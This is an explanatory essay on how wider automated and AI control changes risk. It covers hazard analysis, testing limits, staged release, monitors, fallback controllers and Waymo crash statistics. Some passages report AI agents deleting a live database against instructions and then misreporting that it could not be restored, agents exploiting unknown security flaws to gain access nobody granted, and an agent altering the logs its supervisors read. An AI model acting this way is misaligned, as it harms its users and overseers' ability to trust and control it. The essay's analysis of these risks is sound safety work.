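Researchers have begun to use STPA to study how people could lose control of AI systems. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, compiled a table of possible causes to prompt analysts in STPA's fourth step. For example, the people in charge may react too slowly because the AI acts much faster than they do, or they may set safeguards for a less capable system than the one they have. The table covers only the normal operation of one simple arrangement, in which people control a process that contains an AI. It leaves out groups of AI agents and systems that modify themselves. Barrett and colleagues tried it on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI to look for bomb threats in chat messages. They do not claim that it is the best framework, and they note that no hazard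 analysis is guaranteed to find every hazard.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a coding agent inside a generic AI company. The paper's control structure has a safety team, a software engineer and the agent, all acting directly or indirectly on the company's code. One unsafe action is the safety team shutting the agent down only after it has produced something harmful. This can happen even when the shutdown command works, because the warning may sit in a queue or approval may take too long. Published accounts of monitoring such agents describe reviews done after the agent has finished a session.

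Using a companion method that examines how ordinary variation adds up, the researchers found that a company can switch to a new model overnight while its monitors remain tuned to the old one. Waymo's August release similarly combined a new prediction method with an old rule, but here the monitors, which are a safeguard, no longer fit.

Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and had no operational data, so they could not confirm that any of these problems occur. They accept that other analysts would probably draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They also did not test whether experienced security engineers would have found the same problems without the method.

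Unlike a lift, which cannot alter the readings of its own position sensor, an AI agent with access to a company's computers might be able to alter the logs that its supervisors read. Analysts using STPA already ask how feedback could be wrong, but with such an agent they have to consider deliberate deception as well as faults and delays, which makes the list of possible causes much harder to complete.

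### Tests, simulation and proof

A regression test checks that what worked before a change still works afterwards. Companies collect many of these tests and rerun them for every release. They are good at catching accidental damage to known behaviour, but they cannot catch behaviour that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's test results for GPT-4o looked good partly because none of the tests it used to approve launches measured flattery.

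The lift's old tests probably include one that checks that the doors stay shut until the car is at rest. The new software fails this test, as the engineers expect, because the change is meant to open the doors earlier. They update the test and so remove the only check that protected against the priority rule. The separate tests of the doors and of priority calls both pass. Google recommends integration tests, which run components together, as well as tests of single components. An integration test would find the lift's fault only if it sent a priority call at the right moment.

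Simulation makes it easy to test many timings. If every simulated stop includes a priority call at a random time in the last ten seconds, 9% of the calls fall within the dangerous 0.9 seconds, and 32 stops have a 95% chance of revealing the fault. The engineer has to think of simulating priority calls, but doesn't have to guess the exact timing.

In falsification, a program searches for a failure rather than relying on random runs to produce one. It scores each simulated run by how close the system came to breaking a requirement, then chooses the next run to bring the system closer. For the lift, the score could be how far the doors have opened when the car drives off. If the doors open at 30 centimetres a second, they are 12 centimetres apart when a call comes half a second before the car comes to rest, and 24 centimetres apart when it comes 0.1 seconds before. The search can follow this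 trend to the worst case. But all calls before the last 0.9 seconds score zero, so the search has no trend to follow until a call happens to fall within that interval.

Falsification can also find failures that require a very unlikely combination of events. Adaptive stress testing therefore searches for the most likely route to a failure. If one route needs a single one-in-1,000 event and another needs three independent one-in-50 events, the first is 125 times as likely and the search should rank it higher. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) used the method to find simulated near-collisions involving ACAS X, a system that warns pilots about other aircraft. The method's results depend on realistic probabilities and a realistic simulator, and a search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists.

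A formal proof can rule out a failure, but only in a mathematical model. In model checking, a common technique, a program examines every state that the model can reach. If the lift's model lets the doors start opening while the car is still moving, the program will find the fault, however rare it is. But if the engineer has simplified a stop into a single step, in which the car arrives and the doors open, a priority call cannot interrupt the stop in the model. The program then correctly proves that the car in the model never leaves with its doors open, although the real lift can still do so.

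A proof also covers only the requirements that someone wrote down, as Rushby pointed out. Leveson and Thomas's handbook describes an accident involving software that prevented pilots from using reverse thrust in the air. The software detected a landing partly from the weight on the wheels and how fast they were spinning. On a very wet runway the wheels slid without spinning properly, so the software kept reverse thrust off and the aircraft ran off the end. An engineer could have proved that the software never allowed reverse thrust without these signs of a landing, but the requirement itself was wrong because an aircraft can land without producing them.

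### How many trials a rare fault needs

When a test finds no failures, the number of trials limits how rare any remaining fault must be. If a fault appears with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, which gives a simple rule:

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 trials without a failure, for example, the rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

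A fault that appears once in 100,000 encounters, like the lift's, has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 300,000 encounters. Suppose the manufacturer tests one lift that makes 100 stops a day, and its full fleet has 60 lifts that together make 6,000 a day.

| Encounters | Chance that the fault has appeared | Time for the test fleet | Time for the full fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 100 days | Less than 2 days |
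| 100,000 | 63% | 1,000 days | 17 days |
| 300,000 | 95% | 3,000 days | 50 days |

The test lift would have to run for more than eight years to reveal the fault. The fault will probably appear in the full fleet within two months, while patients are using the lifts.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) made similar calculations for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' actual death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

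At the two million miles a week it covered in October 2025, Waymo's fleet would take a little over two and a half years to drive 275 million miles. The company would change its software many times in that period. Miles driven on earlier versions are still useful evidence, since most of the program stays the same, but they cannot show that the latest change is safe.

Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded that it is impractical to test software for long enough to show that lives can depend on it. Engineers may require such software to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would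 fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours if their failures were independent. If 1% of their failures have a shared cause, they fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. Showing that shared failures are rare enough would take as much testing as before.

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use, that they are independent, and that testers recognise failures. Waymo's freeway entries were not independent, since 12 of the first 13 happened on two days. A test that missed those days would have made the cars look much safer than they were.

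### Silent running and staged release

Before a new version takes control, engineers can run it silently beside the old one. The new version receives the same measurements and calculates what it would do, but only the old version acts. This reveals software crashes and disagreements between the versions under real conditions without putting anyone at risk. This method suits faults like the school-bus one, because the old and new software would have chosen opposite actions at the same bus.

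Silent running cannot reveal a fault that depends on the new version's own actions. In the example of the thermostat with the late sensor, the old version (*k* = 0.25) is in control while the new version (*k* = 1) runs silently. Twenty minutes after the start, the sensor reads 17 °C. The old version warms the room by 0.75 degrees, while the new one calculates a correction of 3 degrees. As the old version gradually brings the room to 20 °C, the new version's calculated corrections shrink to zero. The record shows no sign of a fault, although the new version would have made the temperature swing between 16 and 24 °C if it had been in control.

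In a staged release, a company gives the new version control of a few units first and adds more if nothing goes wrong. This table assumes that the lift manufacturer spends a week on each stage:

| Lifts with the new version | Stops in the week | Chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 fault | Chance of seeing a one-in-100,000 fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,100 | 88% | 2% |
| 12 | 8,400 | Over 99.9% | 8% |
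| 30 | 21,000 | Almost certain | 19% |

The first stage will probably reveal the common fault while 57 of the 60 lifts still run the old software. The rare fault has a 73% chance of going undetected in all three stages.

Some faults appear only when many units have the new version. If 50 of the 1,000 cars in the earlier charging example start at midnight, they add 350 kilowatts to demand, far below the evening peak of 3,200. A trial with those 50 would not reveal the 7,500-kilowatt peak that all 1,000 cause. Running the new version for longer does not reveal a fault either if the conditions that trigger it are absent. Microsoft's July defect, for example, stayed hidden for months after a gradual release.

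A staged release also needs someone who watches the results and has the authority to stop it. Google's quota system had a waiting period of several weeks, but nobody knew there was anything to check.

### Monitors and fallback controllers

A runtime monitor checks a system while it operates and intervenes when a measurement crosses a limit. In the Simplex architecture, an advanced controller normally runs the system, and a simpler one, which engineers can verify more thoroughly, takes over when the monitor detects unsafe behaviour. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) explains that engineers developed this architecture for controllers that perform well but cannot provide the required guarantees on their own. Later versions apply it to neural networks.

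A monitor can stop harm from a fault that nobody has identified. For the lift, it could apply an emergency brake whenever the car moves away from a floor with its doors open, whatever the cause. But it has to act quickly. Suppose the car accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, and the brake slows it at the same rate after a delay of *t* seconds. The car travels *t*²/2 metres before the brake takes hold and the same distance again while stopping, or *t*² metres in all. With a delay of 0.4 seconds, it moves 16 centimetres. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, it moves 2.25 metres, which is most of a storey. Shutting down a coding agent has the same weakness, because a correct command can come too late to prevent the harm.

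A fallback also needs a safe state to move to. A lift can stop where it is, but a robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane may block an ambulance, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop.

The method is hardest to apply when several controllers share a system. Belter and Głąbowski reviewed research on mobile networks in which separate AI programs manage radio capacity, energy use and computing resources. Decisions that are acceptable alone may be harmful together, and Belter and Głąbowski found no general mechanism for checking their combined effect while the network runs. In O-RAN, an open design for mobile networks, existing safeguards mostly use fixed rules. They may suppress some of the conflicting actions, or undo a change after performance has dropped.

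A monitor that compares each plan only with the current load can approve two plans that together overload a radio mast. In an invented example, a mast with capacity for 100 users serves 60. An energy-saving program plans to switch off a neighbouring mast and move its 30 users to this one, while a program that reduces delays plans to move 20 other users there. The monitor approves both plans because either one alone would keep the load within capacity, at 90 or 80 users, but together they bring it to 110.

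Belter and Głąbowski propose recording the assumptions behind each approval and checking them again when something changes. Approval of the energy-saving plan would hold only while the mast serves at most 70 users, so it would lapse when the other program raised the number to 80. They offer an initial design and a formal model but have not yet tested them in a network. Their approach would also miss any assumption nobody recorded, so it depends on the same kind of foresight as hazard analysis.

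### Incident reports and rollback

People who use or encounter a system can report problems that its designers never thought to monitor. These reports help only if someone recognises the problem and passes on the relevant details. Austin's bus drivers reported none of the early Waymo violations, and the Lion Air crew that survived an MCAS activation left out details that could have warned the next crew.

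Rollback, which means restoring the previous version, is quick because engineers do not have to understand the fault first. It worked for GPT-4o in about a day. It works only if the release caused the problem and the old version still fits its surroundings. Undoing the latest release could not fix Microsoft's defect, which was months old, and Waymo had no earlier version known to handle closed freeway lanes. The hospital could restore its old lift software the same day if someone connected the accident with a change to the doors.

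## Why wider control raises the risk, and when it does not

The hospital lift's rare door fault would probably take years to appear in one lift but only weeks in a fleet of sixty, because the same software has more opportunities to fail. Wider control can also add risk by creating more interactions, making many units fail together, and removing people or systems that used to correct errors.

### Exposure and interactions

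Suppose robotaxis mishandle a situation that arises once in a million miles. Ten cars that each drive 1,000 miles a week will encounter it about once in two years, but two thousand cars will encounter it twice a week. The number of failures can grow even while the controller improves. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, although the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor. Driving more miles does not by itself make each mile more dangerous, and total harm still falls if the cars replace drivers who would have crashed more often.

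The number of possible interactions between pairs of controllers grows faster than the number of controllers. A system with *n* controllers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 controllers form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950. The table assumes that each linked pair has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a harmful conflict.

| Controllers | Linked pairs | Expected conflicts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
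| 10, all linked | 45 | 0.05 | 4% |
| 100, all linked | 4,950 | 5 | 99% |
| 100, each linked to four others | 200 | 0.2 | 18% |

The last row shows that the danger comes mainly from the links. Testing every pair of controllers would still miss conflicts that arise only when three interact, and 100 controllers can form 161,700 groups of three.

Microsoft's cloud service Azure had an outage on 23 July 2026 because a safety check considered devices only one at a time. Lorin Hochstein discusses Microsoft's review of the outage in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), a collection of posts from his blog, Surfing Complexity. Engineers had planned to repair one optical device, but the program that works out which equipment a repair affects had a defect, which extended the job to every optical device carrying traffic out of a data centre. The safety check was not designed for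 a request that large. It approved each device without assessing the effect of isolating them all, and the data centre lost its connection to the wider network.

### Correlation and lost correction

Two fleets of 1,000 units can have the same average failure rate but very different worst days. In one, each unit has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, independently of the rest. In the other, all 1,000 fail together on 1% of days.

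| | Independent failures | Joint failures |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 10 | 10 |
| Days without any failure | About 1 in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Days with more than 30 failures | Fewer than 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 |

A company that can rescue 30 units a day will almost always cope with the first fleet. With the second, it will be idle for months and then leave 970 units stranded. Even if only a tenth of each unit's risk comes from a shared cause, the whole fleet will fail about once every three years, though the average is still 10 failures a day.

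Removing a source of correction can make a better controller more harmful. Suppose a controller issues 1,000 bad commands a year and a human reviewer catches 90% of them, so 100 take effect. A new version issues half as many bad commands, and the company dismisses the reviewer because the controller has improved. Now 500 bad commands take effect each year. Without the reviewer, the new version would have to issue 90% fewer bad commands than the old one to keep that number at 100.

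Companies may not know how much correction they are removing, because the errors people catch often go unrecorded. The people who remain can also lose the skill to intervene. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) raises this risk about long reliance on AI. In aviation, for example, the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected in 2009 when ice blocked the airspeed sensors. The pilots, who had little training in flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

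Automatic correction can also become unavailable. In July, Azure's system for undoing failed changes detected the trouble and repeatedly tried to restore the devices, but it could not reach them because it depended on the connection that had just failed.

### Ashby, Perrow and degrees of control

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of the study of control in machines and living things, explained in 1956 why controllers tend to become complicated. His law of requisite variety states that a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. In the simplest case, where any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance:

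number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

With 12 disturbances and three responses, at least four outcomes are possible, so the controller cannot hold the process at a single target. It would need 12 responses to do that.

Chin and colleagues apply the law to a thermostat. The heating must be powerful enough for a blizzard, and the thermostat must measure the temperature often enough. A thermostat that takes one reading a year will fail however large the boiler is. They also distinguish what a system could do from what it will do in practice. For example, a powerful boiler may still be too weak for the blizzard if its owner has set it never to run at full power.

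Ashby's law is an argument both for and against wider control. A controller with too few responses will fail in unfamiliar conditions, as Waymo's cars did at closed freeway lanes. But adding responses makes the controller more complicated, which, as Surfing Complexity points out, makes its behaviour harder for people to predict.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that serious accidents are rare but inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack and no easy way to pause. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so staff have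 time to fix a timetable clash. A dam is tightly coupled, but people understand fairly well how it can fail. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

Perrow thought that managers of these systems have two needs that they can't fully meet together. They need people on the spot who are free to improvise when unexpected interactions occur, but they also need central control and drilled responses, because tight coupling leaves no time to improvise.

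Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which seemed to have escaped the dilemma. These included air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers, which land jets on a crowded, moving deck with few serious accidents. A carrier has a strict hierarchy, but during flight operations authority passes to whoever knows most about the immediate problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Crews train constantly, several people watch each landing, and the Navy encourages crew members to report their own mistakes.

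The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the safety record of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a series of close calls played down in the official record, and sided mostly with Perrow. His evidence is a reason for caution about the Berkeley studies, since an organisation can look reliable because its near misses are secret or because it has been lucky. But Perrow's theory is hard to refute, because a system without accidents may not have had one yet, and one with many may count as more complex in hindsight. The carriers do show that slack, practice and the authority to stop can reduce the danger, though few companies would accept the extra staff and training required. These measures also depend on people having time to intervene, which they do not have when solar plants disconnect from a grid within a second.

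Chin and colleagues treat control as a matter of degree. They define being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and give four requirements:

- The people or organisation can set goals and change them.
- The system they use can sense, decide and act.
- It has enough variety in Ashby's sense.
- Its parts pursue compatible goals.

People lose some control when any of these fails, but they may lose it at one level and keep it at another. A delivery company can control whether parcels arrive on time without controlling how its drivers take each corner. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it, for example when fake AI-generated evidence overwhelms a court.

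Chin and colleagues also describe a trade-off in any widening of scope. Giving a subsystem more freedom helps it deal with surprises, but also gives it more ways to work against the goals of the whole system. Their framework is better at classifying failures than predicting them, because it has no measure of how likely a failure is. It is also broad enough to count a lorry driver's heart attack as a loss of control. Here it is mainly useful for distinguishing the scope of a machine from the control that people have. A machine with a narrower scope, such as a boiler too weak for the winter, can leave people with less control over what they care about.

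### When wider control is safer

Some AI researchers argue that complex adaptive systems are inherently hard to control because their parts adjust to each other and to outside intervention. For example, new highways attract more drivers and fill up, and bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics. These researchers expect large neural networks to be similarly hard to control, because training shapes them as a whole and engineers cannot divide them into separate modules with known functions.

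The units of a neural network, unlike drivers and bacteria, have no interests of their own, which is an obvious objection to the comparison. The researchers answer that the network's users do adapt, for instance by looking for prompts that get past its restrictions. This answer is good for a public chatbot but weaker for a program that cools a data centre. The examples are also a selection of failures. Antibiotics still cure most of the infections doctors prescribe them for, so control is still possible despite resistance, though it needs maintenance.

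Separate controllers can cause trouble because each one's scope is too narrow. Suppose an office has a heater set to keep the room at 21 °C or above and an air conditioner set to keep it at 20 °C or below. On a mild day, the room stays between the two settings, so both machines run continuously. If each moves 3 kilowatts of heat, their effects cancel and the owner pays to run both. A single controller for both machines could prevent this with one line of code. Similarly, the cars that damped traffic waves had a wider goal than maintaining their own gap, and Spain's renewable plants might have helped to prevent the blackout if the rules had let them control voltage.

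Merging controllers does not remove every conflict. Ten rules in one program have as many pairs that could conflict as ten separate devices do, and Waymo's school-bus conflict arose between two rules in the same car. But after merging, one team can at least read all the rules and decide which should prevail.

A fleet can also learn from a single failure, because one software update corrects every car. The benefit depends on how quickly engineers find a fix. If a fault causes one incident per million miles and the fix takes eight weeks from the first incident:

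expected incidents before the fix = 1 + incidents per mile × miles per week × 8

| Miles per week | Average wait for the first incident | Expected incidents before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 50 weeks | 1.2 |
| 2 million | Half a week | 17 |

The large fleet finds and fixes the fault almost a year earlier, but it has about 15 times as many incidents before the fix because the engineers need the same eight weeks in either case. If a large fleet can stop using the faulty function on the first day, it still finds the fault early and avoids most of the harm.

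Aviation is the strongest historical evidence that wider automatic control need not make a system more dangerous. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) estimated that the risk of death on a commercial flight fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Autopilots and automatic protections took over much of the flying in that period. Engines, training, weather forecasts and accident investigation improved too, so automation explains only part of the decline. Airlines also kept two pilots in the cockpit, and regulators examined each new type of aircraft, so the record is evidence only for automation combined with these safeguards.

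### Robotaxi crash rates

Robotaxis allow a more direct comparison, because they and human drivers use the same streets in the same years. Waymo's own analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, independently studied earlier years and summarises the study in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Smart Cities Dive gives the rates behind the institute's headline figure.

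| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Crashes counted | Any reported injury | Serious enough that a person would typically tell the police |
| Waymo's crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human drivers' crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Difference | 82% lower | 68% lower |

Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Its figures imply about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, chance could explain part of the gap, but even the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for Waymo's count is about nine.

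Any such comparison is difficult mainly because human and robotaxi crashes are not counted the same way. Robotaxi companies must report even very minor contacts, while human drivers leave about a third of injury crashes unreported. Waymo takes its human figures from police records in the areas where its cars drive, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where they drive most, and raises the injury figure to allow for unreported crashes. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

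The institute's researchers instead read the crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes qualified, across all the companies they studied. Waymo's advantage ranged from 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin its crash rate was 4% higher, though the sample was small. *Rise of the machines*, the underlying paper, calls reading reports this way "unsustainable" as fleets grow. David Harkey, the institute's president, said that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion.

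*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), published six months before the institute's study, quotes several critics who doubt that such figures settle the matter. One of them, Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, said he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis. The institute's study largely meets that objection, although it still relies on mileage data that Waymo supplies voluntarily. Liu also pointed out that the cars had mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Leaving freeways out of the human figures makes the comparison fairer, but the result then does not show how Waymo's cars perform on freeways.

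Phil Koopman noted that Waymo's cars drive about half of their California miles without passengers. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, so its crashes will injure fewer people even if it drives no better. This could explain some of the gap in injury crashes, but not the 93% reduction that Waymo reports in crashes that injure pedestrians.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, noted that Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. Americans drive about 80 million miles per death, so human drivers would average about 1.6 deaths over that distance. Two crashes are too few to show that Waymo is worse, because they are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about a seventh to four and a half times the human rate. Waymo's Trent Victor agreed that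 the mileage was too low to draw conclusions about deaths alone, and Koopman estimated that a clear comparison would need about two billion miles.

The choice of human drivers for comparison also matters. A report by Impact NYC compared Waymo with New York's for-hire drivers and found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes but a significantly higher rate of serious ones. Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, rejects the finding. The higher rate is hard to reconcile with three serious crashes in 271 million miles, unless the report defines a serious crash differently.

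Koopman's objection that matters most for wider control is that each software update changes the driver. He thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, counting safe miles from zero again. Suppose Waymo did this every eight weeks while driving two million miles a week. Over those 16 million miles, its cars would have about 11 injury crashes at the current rate, against 60 for human drivers, so each version could still show an advantage in injury crashes. But human drivers would average only 0.2 deaths over that distance, so no version would run long enough to show whether it has fewer fatal crashes.

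On balance, the evidence is good that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries per mile than human drivers on city streets. More driving could offset this, as Koopman warns, but mileage would have to rise more than fivefold to cancel an 82% reduction. The figures are weaker evidence about correlated failures, because a fleet can have an excellent average for years until one release or one blackout affects all its cars. Crash data also leave out blocked ambulances and illegally passed school buses.

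### AI agents in operations

Companies have begun to let AI agents run computer systems as well as write software for them. Boris Tane, who has founded a company on this idea, proposes that agents should respond to outages first and call a person only when they cannot solve the problem. Hochstein, writing on Surfing Complexity, treats this as a new form of control automation, since operations work means acting to keep a system healthy.

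Hochstein expects some teams to adopt the proposal and the agents to resolve many incidents. To do so, the agents need permission to act without asking. He forecasts that they will eventually face an incident they cannot handle, fail to recognise this in time, and make the outage worse with their repairs before anyone steps in. The people who take over will then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have changed, perhaps while the agents are still making changes.

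The forecast has no date or probability. It is plausible because automatic recovery has already prolonged outages at AWS and elsewhere, and an agent has far more possible actions than a failover program. But human engineers also make outages worse, as Hochstein acknowledges in his own conjecture about reliable systems. A fair test would compare how often agents and people make similar incidents worse, and how long recovery takes afterwards.

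Agents with operational access have already caused damage. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit when it deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit responded by separating the databases that agents use for development from the live ones.

In December 2025 an AWS tool that reports customers' spending went down in one region after an engineer let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The Financial Times reported that the agent had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon blamed the engineer's overly broad access permissions and said the same could have happened with any tool. Both accounts can be true, because the agent chose a drastic action and the permissions allowed it.

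These failures came from scope as much as capability. Capability determines how often an agent makes a mistake, while scope determines how much damage a mistake can do. Suppose one agent can only restart single servers. It makes mistakes in 5% of 1,000 tasks, and each mistake takes an hour to fix, for a total of 50 hours. A more capable agent makes mistakes in only 1% of 1,000 tasks, but because it performs better, its owner trusts it to rebuild whole databases, and each mistake takes ten hours to fix. The total rises to 100 hours, even though the agent makes fewer mistakes.

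The distinction is less clear for very capable agents. Surfing Complexity describes a talk by OpenAI about agents whose behaviour led to security incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To finish their work, the agents exploited previously unknown flaws to get past internal security measures, gaining access that nobody had granted them. An ordinary controller's scope is whatever its designers connect it to. If an agent can find new security flaws, however, written permissions limit its scope only when the technical barriers behind them can stop it.

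### Limits on scope and their costs

Engineers can reduce the risks of wide control by capping how strongly a controller acts. A cap works against faults that nobody has identified, but by Ashby's law it also limits the disturbances the controller can counteract. Suppose a room loses 150 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. A heater capped at 3 kilowatts can keep the room at most 20 degrees warmer than outside, so it can hold 20 °C until the outdoor temperature drops below zero. At −10 °C outside, the room cools to 10 °C. An engineer has to decide whether a cold room or a runaway heater is worse, and the answer may differ between a warehouse and a hospital.

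Using several designs makes it less likely that every unit fails together. If half of the 1,000 units described earlier use a second design, and each design fails independently on 1% of days, the whole fleet fails on one day in 10,000 instead of one in 100. But half the fleet fails on about 2% of days, so incidents are about twice as frequent, and the average is still 10 unit failures a day. Diversity therefore helps most where damage grows faster than the number of failed units. For example, a grid may have reserves to cover the loss of one large power station but not five. The owner has to pay to develop, test and update both designs. The designs may still share a fault if their makers misread the same standard, as the solar inverter manufacturers in California did.

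Splitting 100 fully linked controllers into ten isolated groups of ten cuts the number of linked pairs from 4,950 to 450. But the groups can no longer coordinate, so a heater in one and an air conditioner in another could work against each other again. Separation can also slow repairs, because an agent or engineer who cannot reach the live system cannot fix it.

Expanding in stages limits the harm a new fault can do before someone finds it. *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, part of an online textbook, advises scaling up systems that already work, since this is more likely to succeed than building a large system from scratch. It also warns that a small version being safe does not guarantee that a large one will be. Permits tied to fleet size are meant to address this problem.

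Delay does harm if the controller is better than what it replaces. On Waymo's figures, human drivers have 3.1 more injury crashes per million miles than its cars do. If a permit delayed 100 million robotaxi miles, and average human drivers covered the same distance instead, there would be about 310 more injury crashes. But robotaxis drive many miles empty between passengers. If half the miles are empty, and the passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, the human drivers would cover only 50 million miles and have about 189 injury crashes, against 67 for the robotaxis. The delay would then cause about 120 more injury crashes. A check is worth that delay if it is expected to prevent more harm than this. That is plausible for a check that looks for faults that could affect the whole fleet at once, and much less so for a paperwork review.
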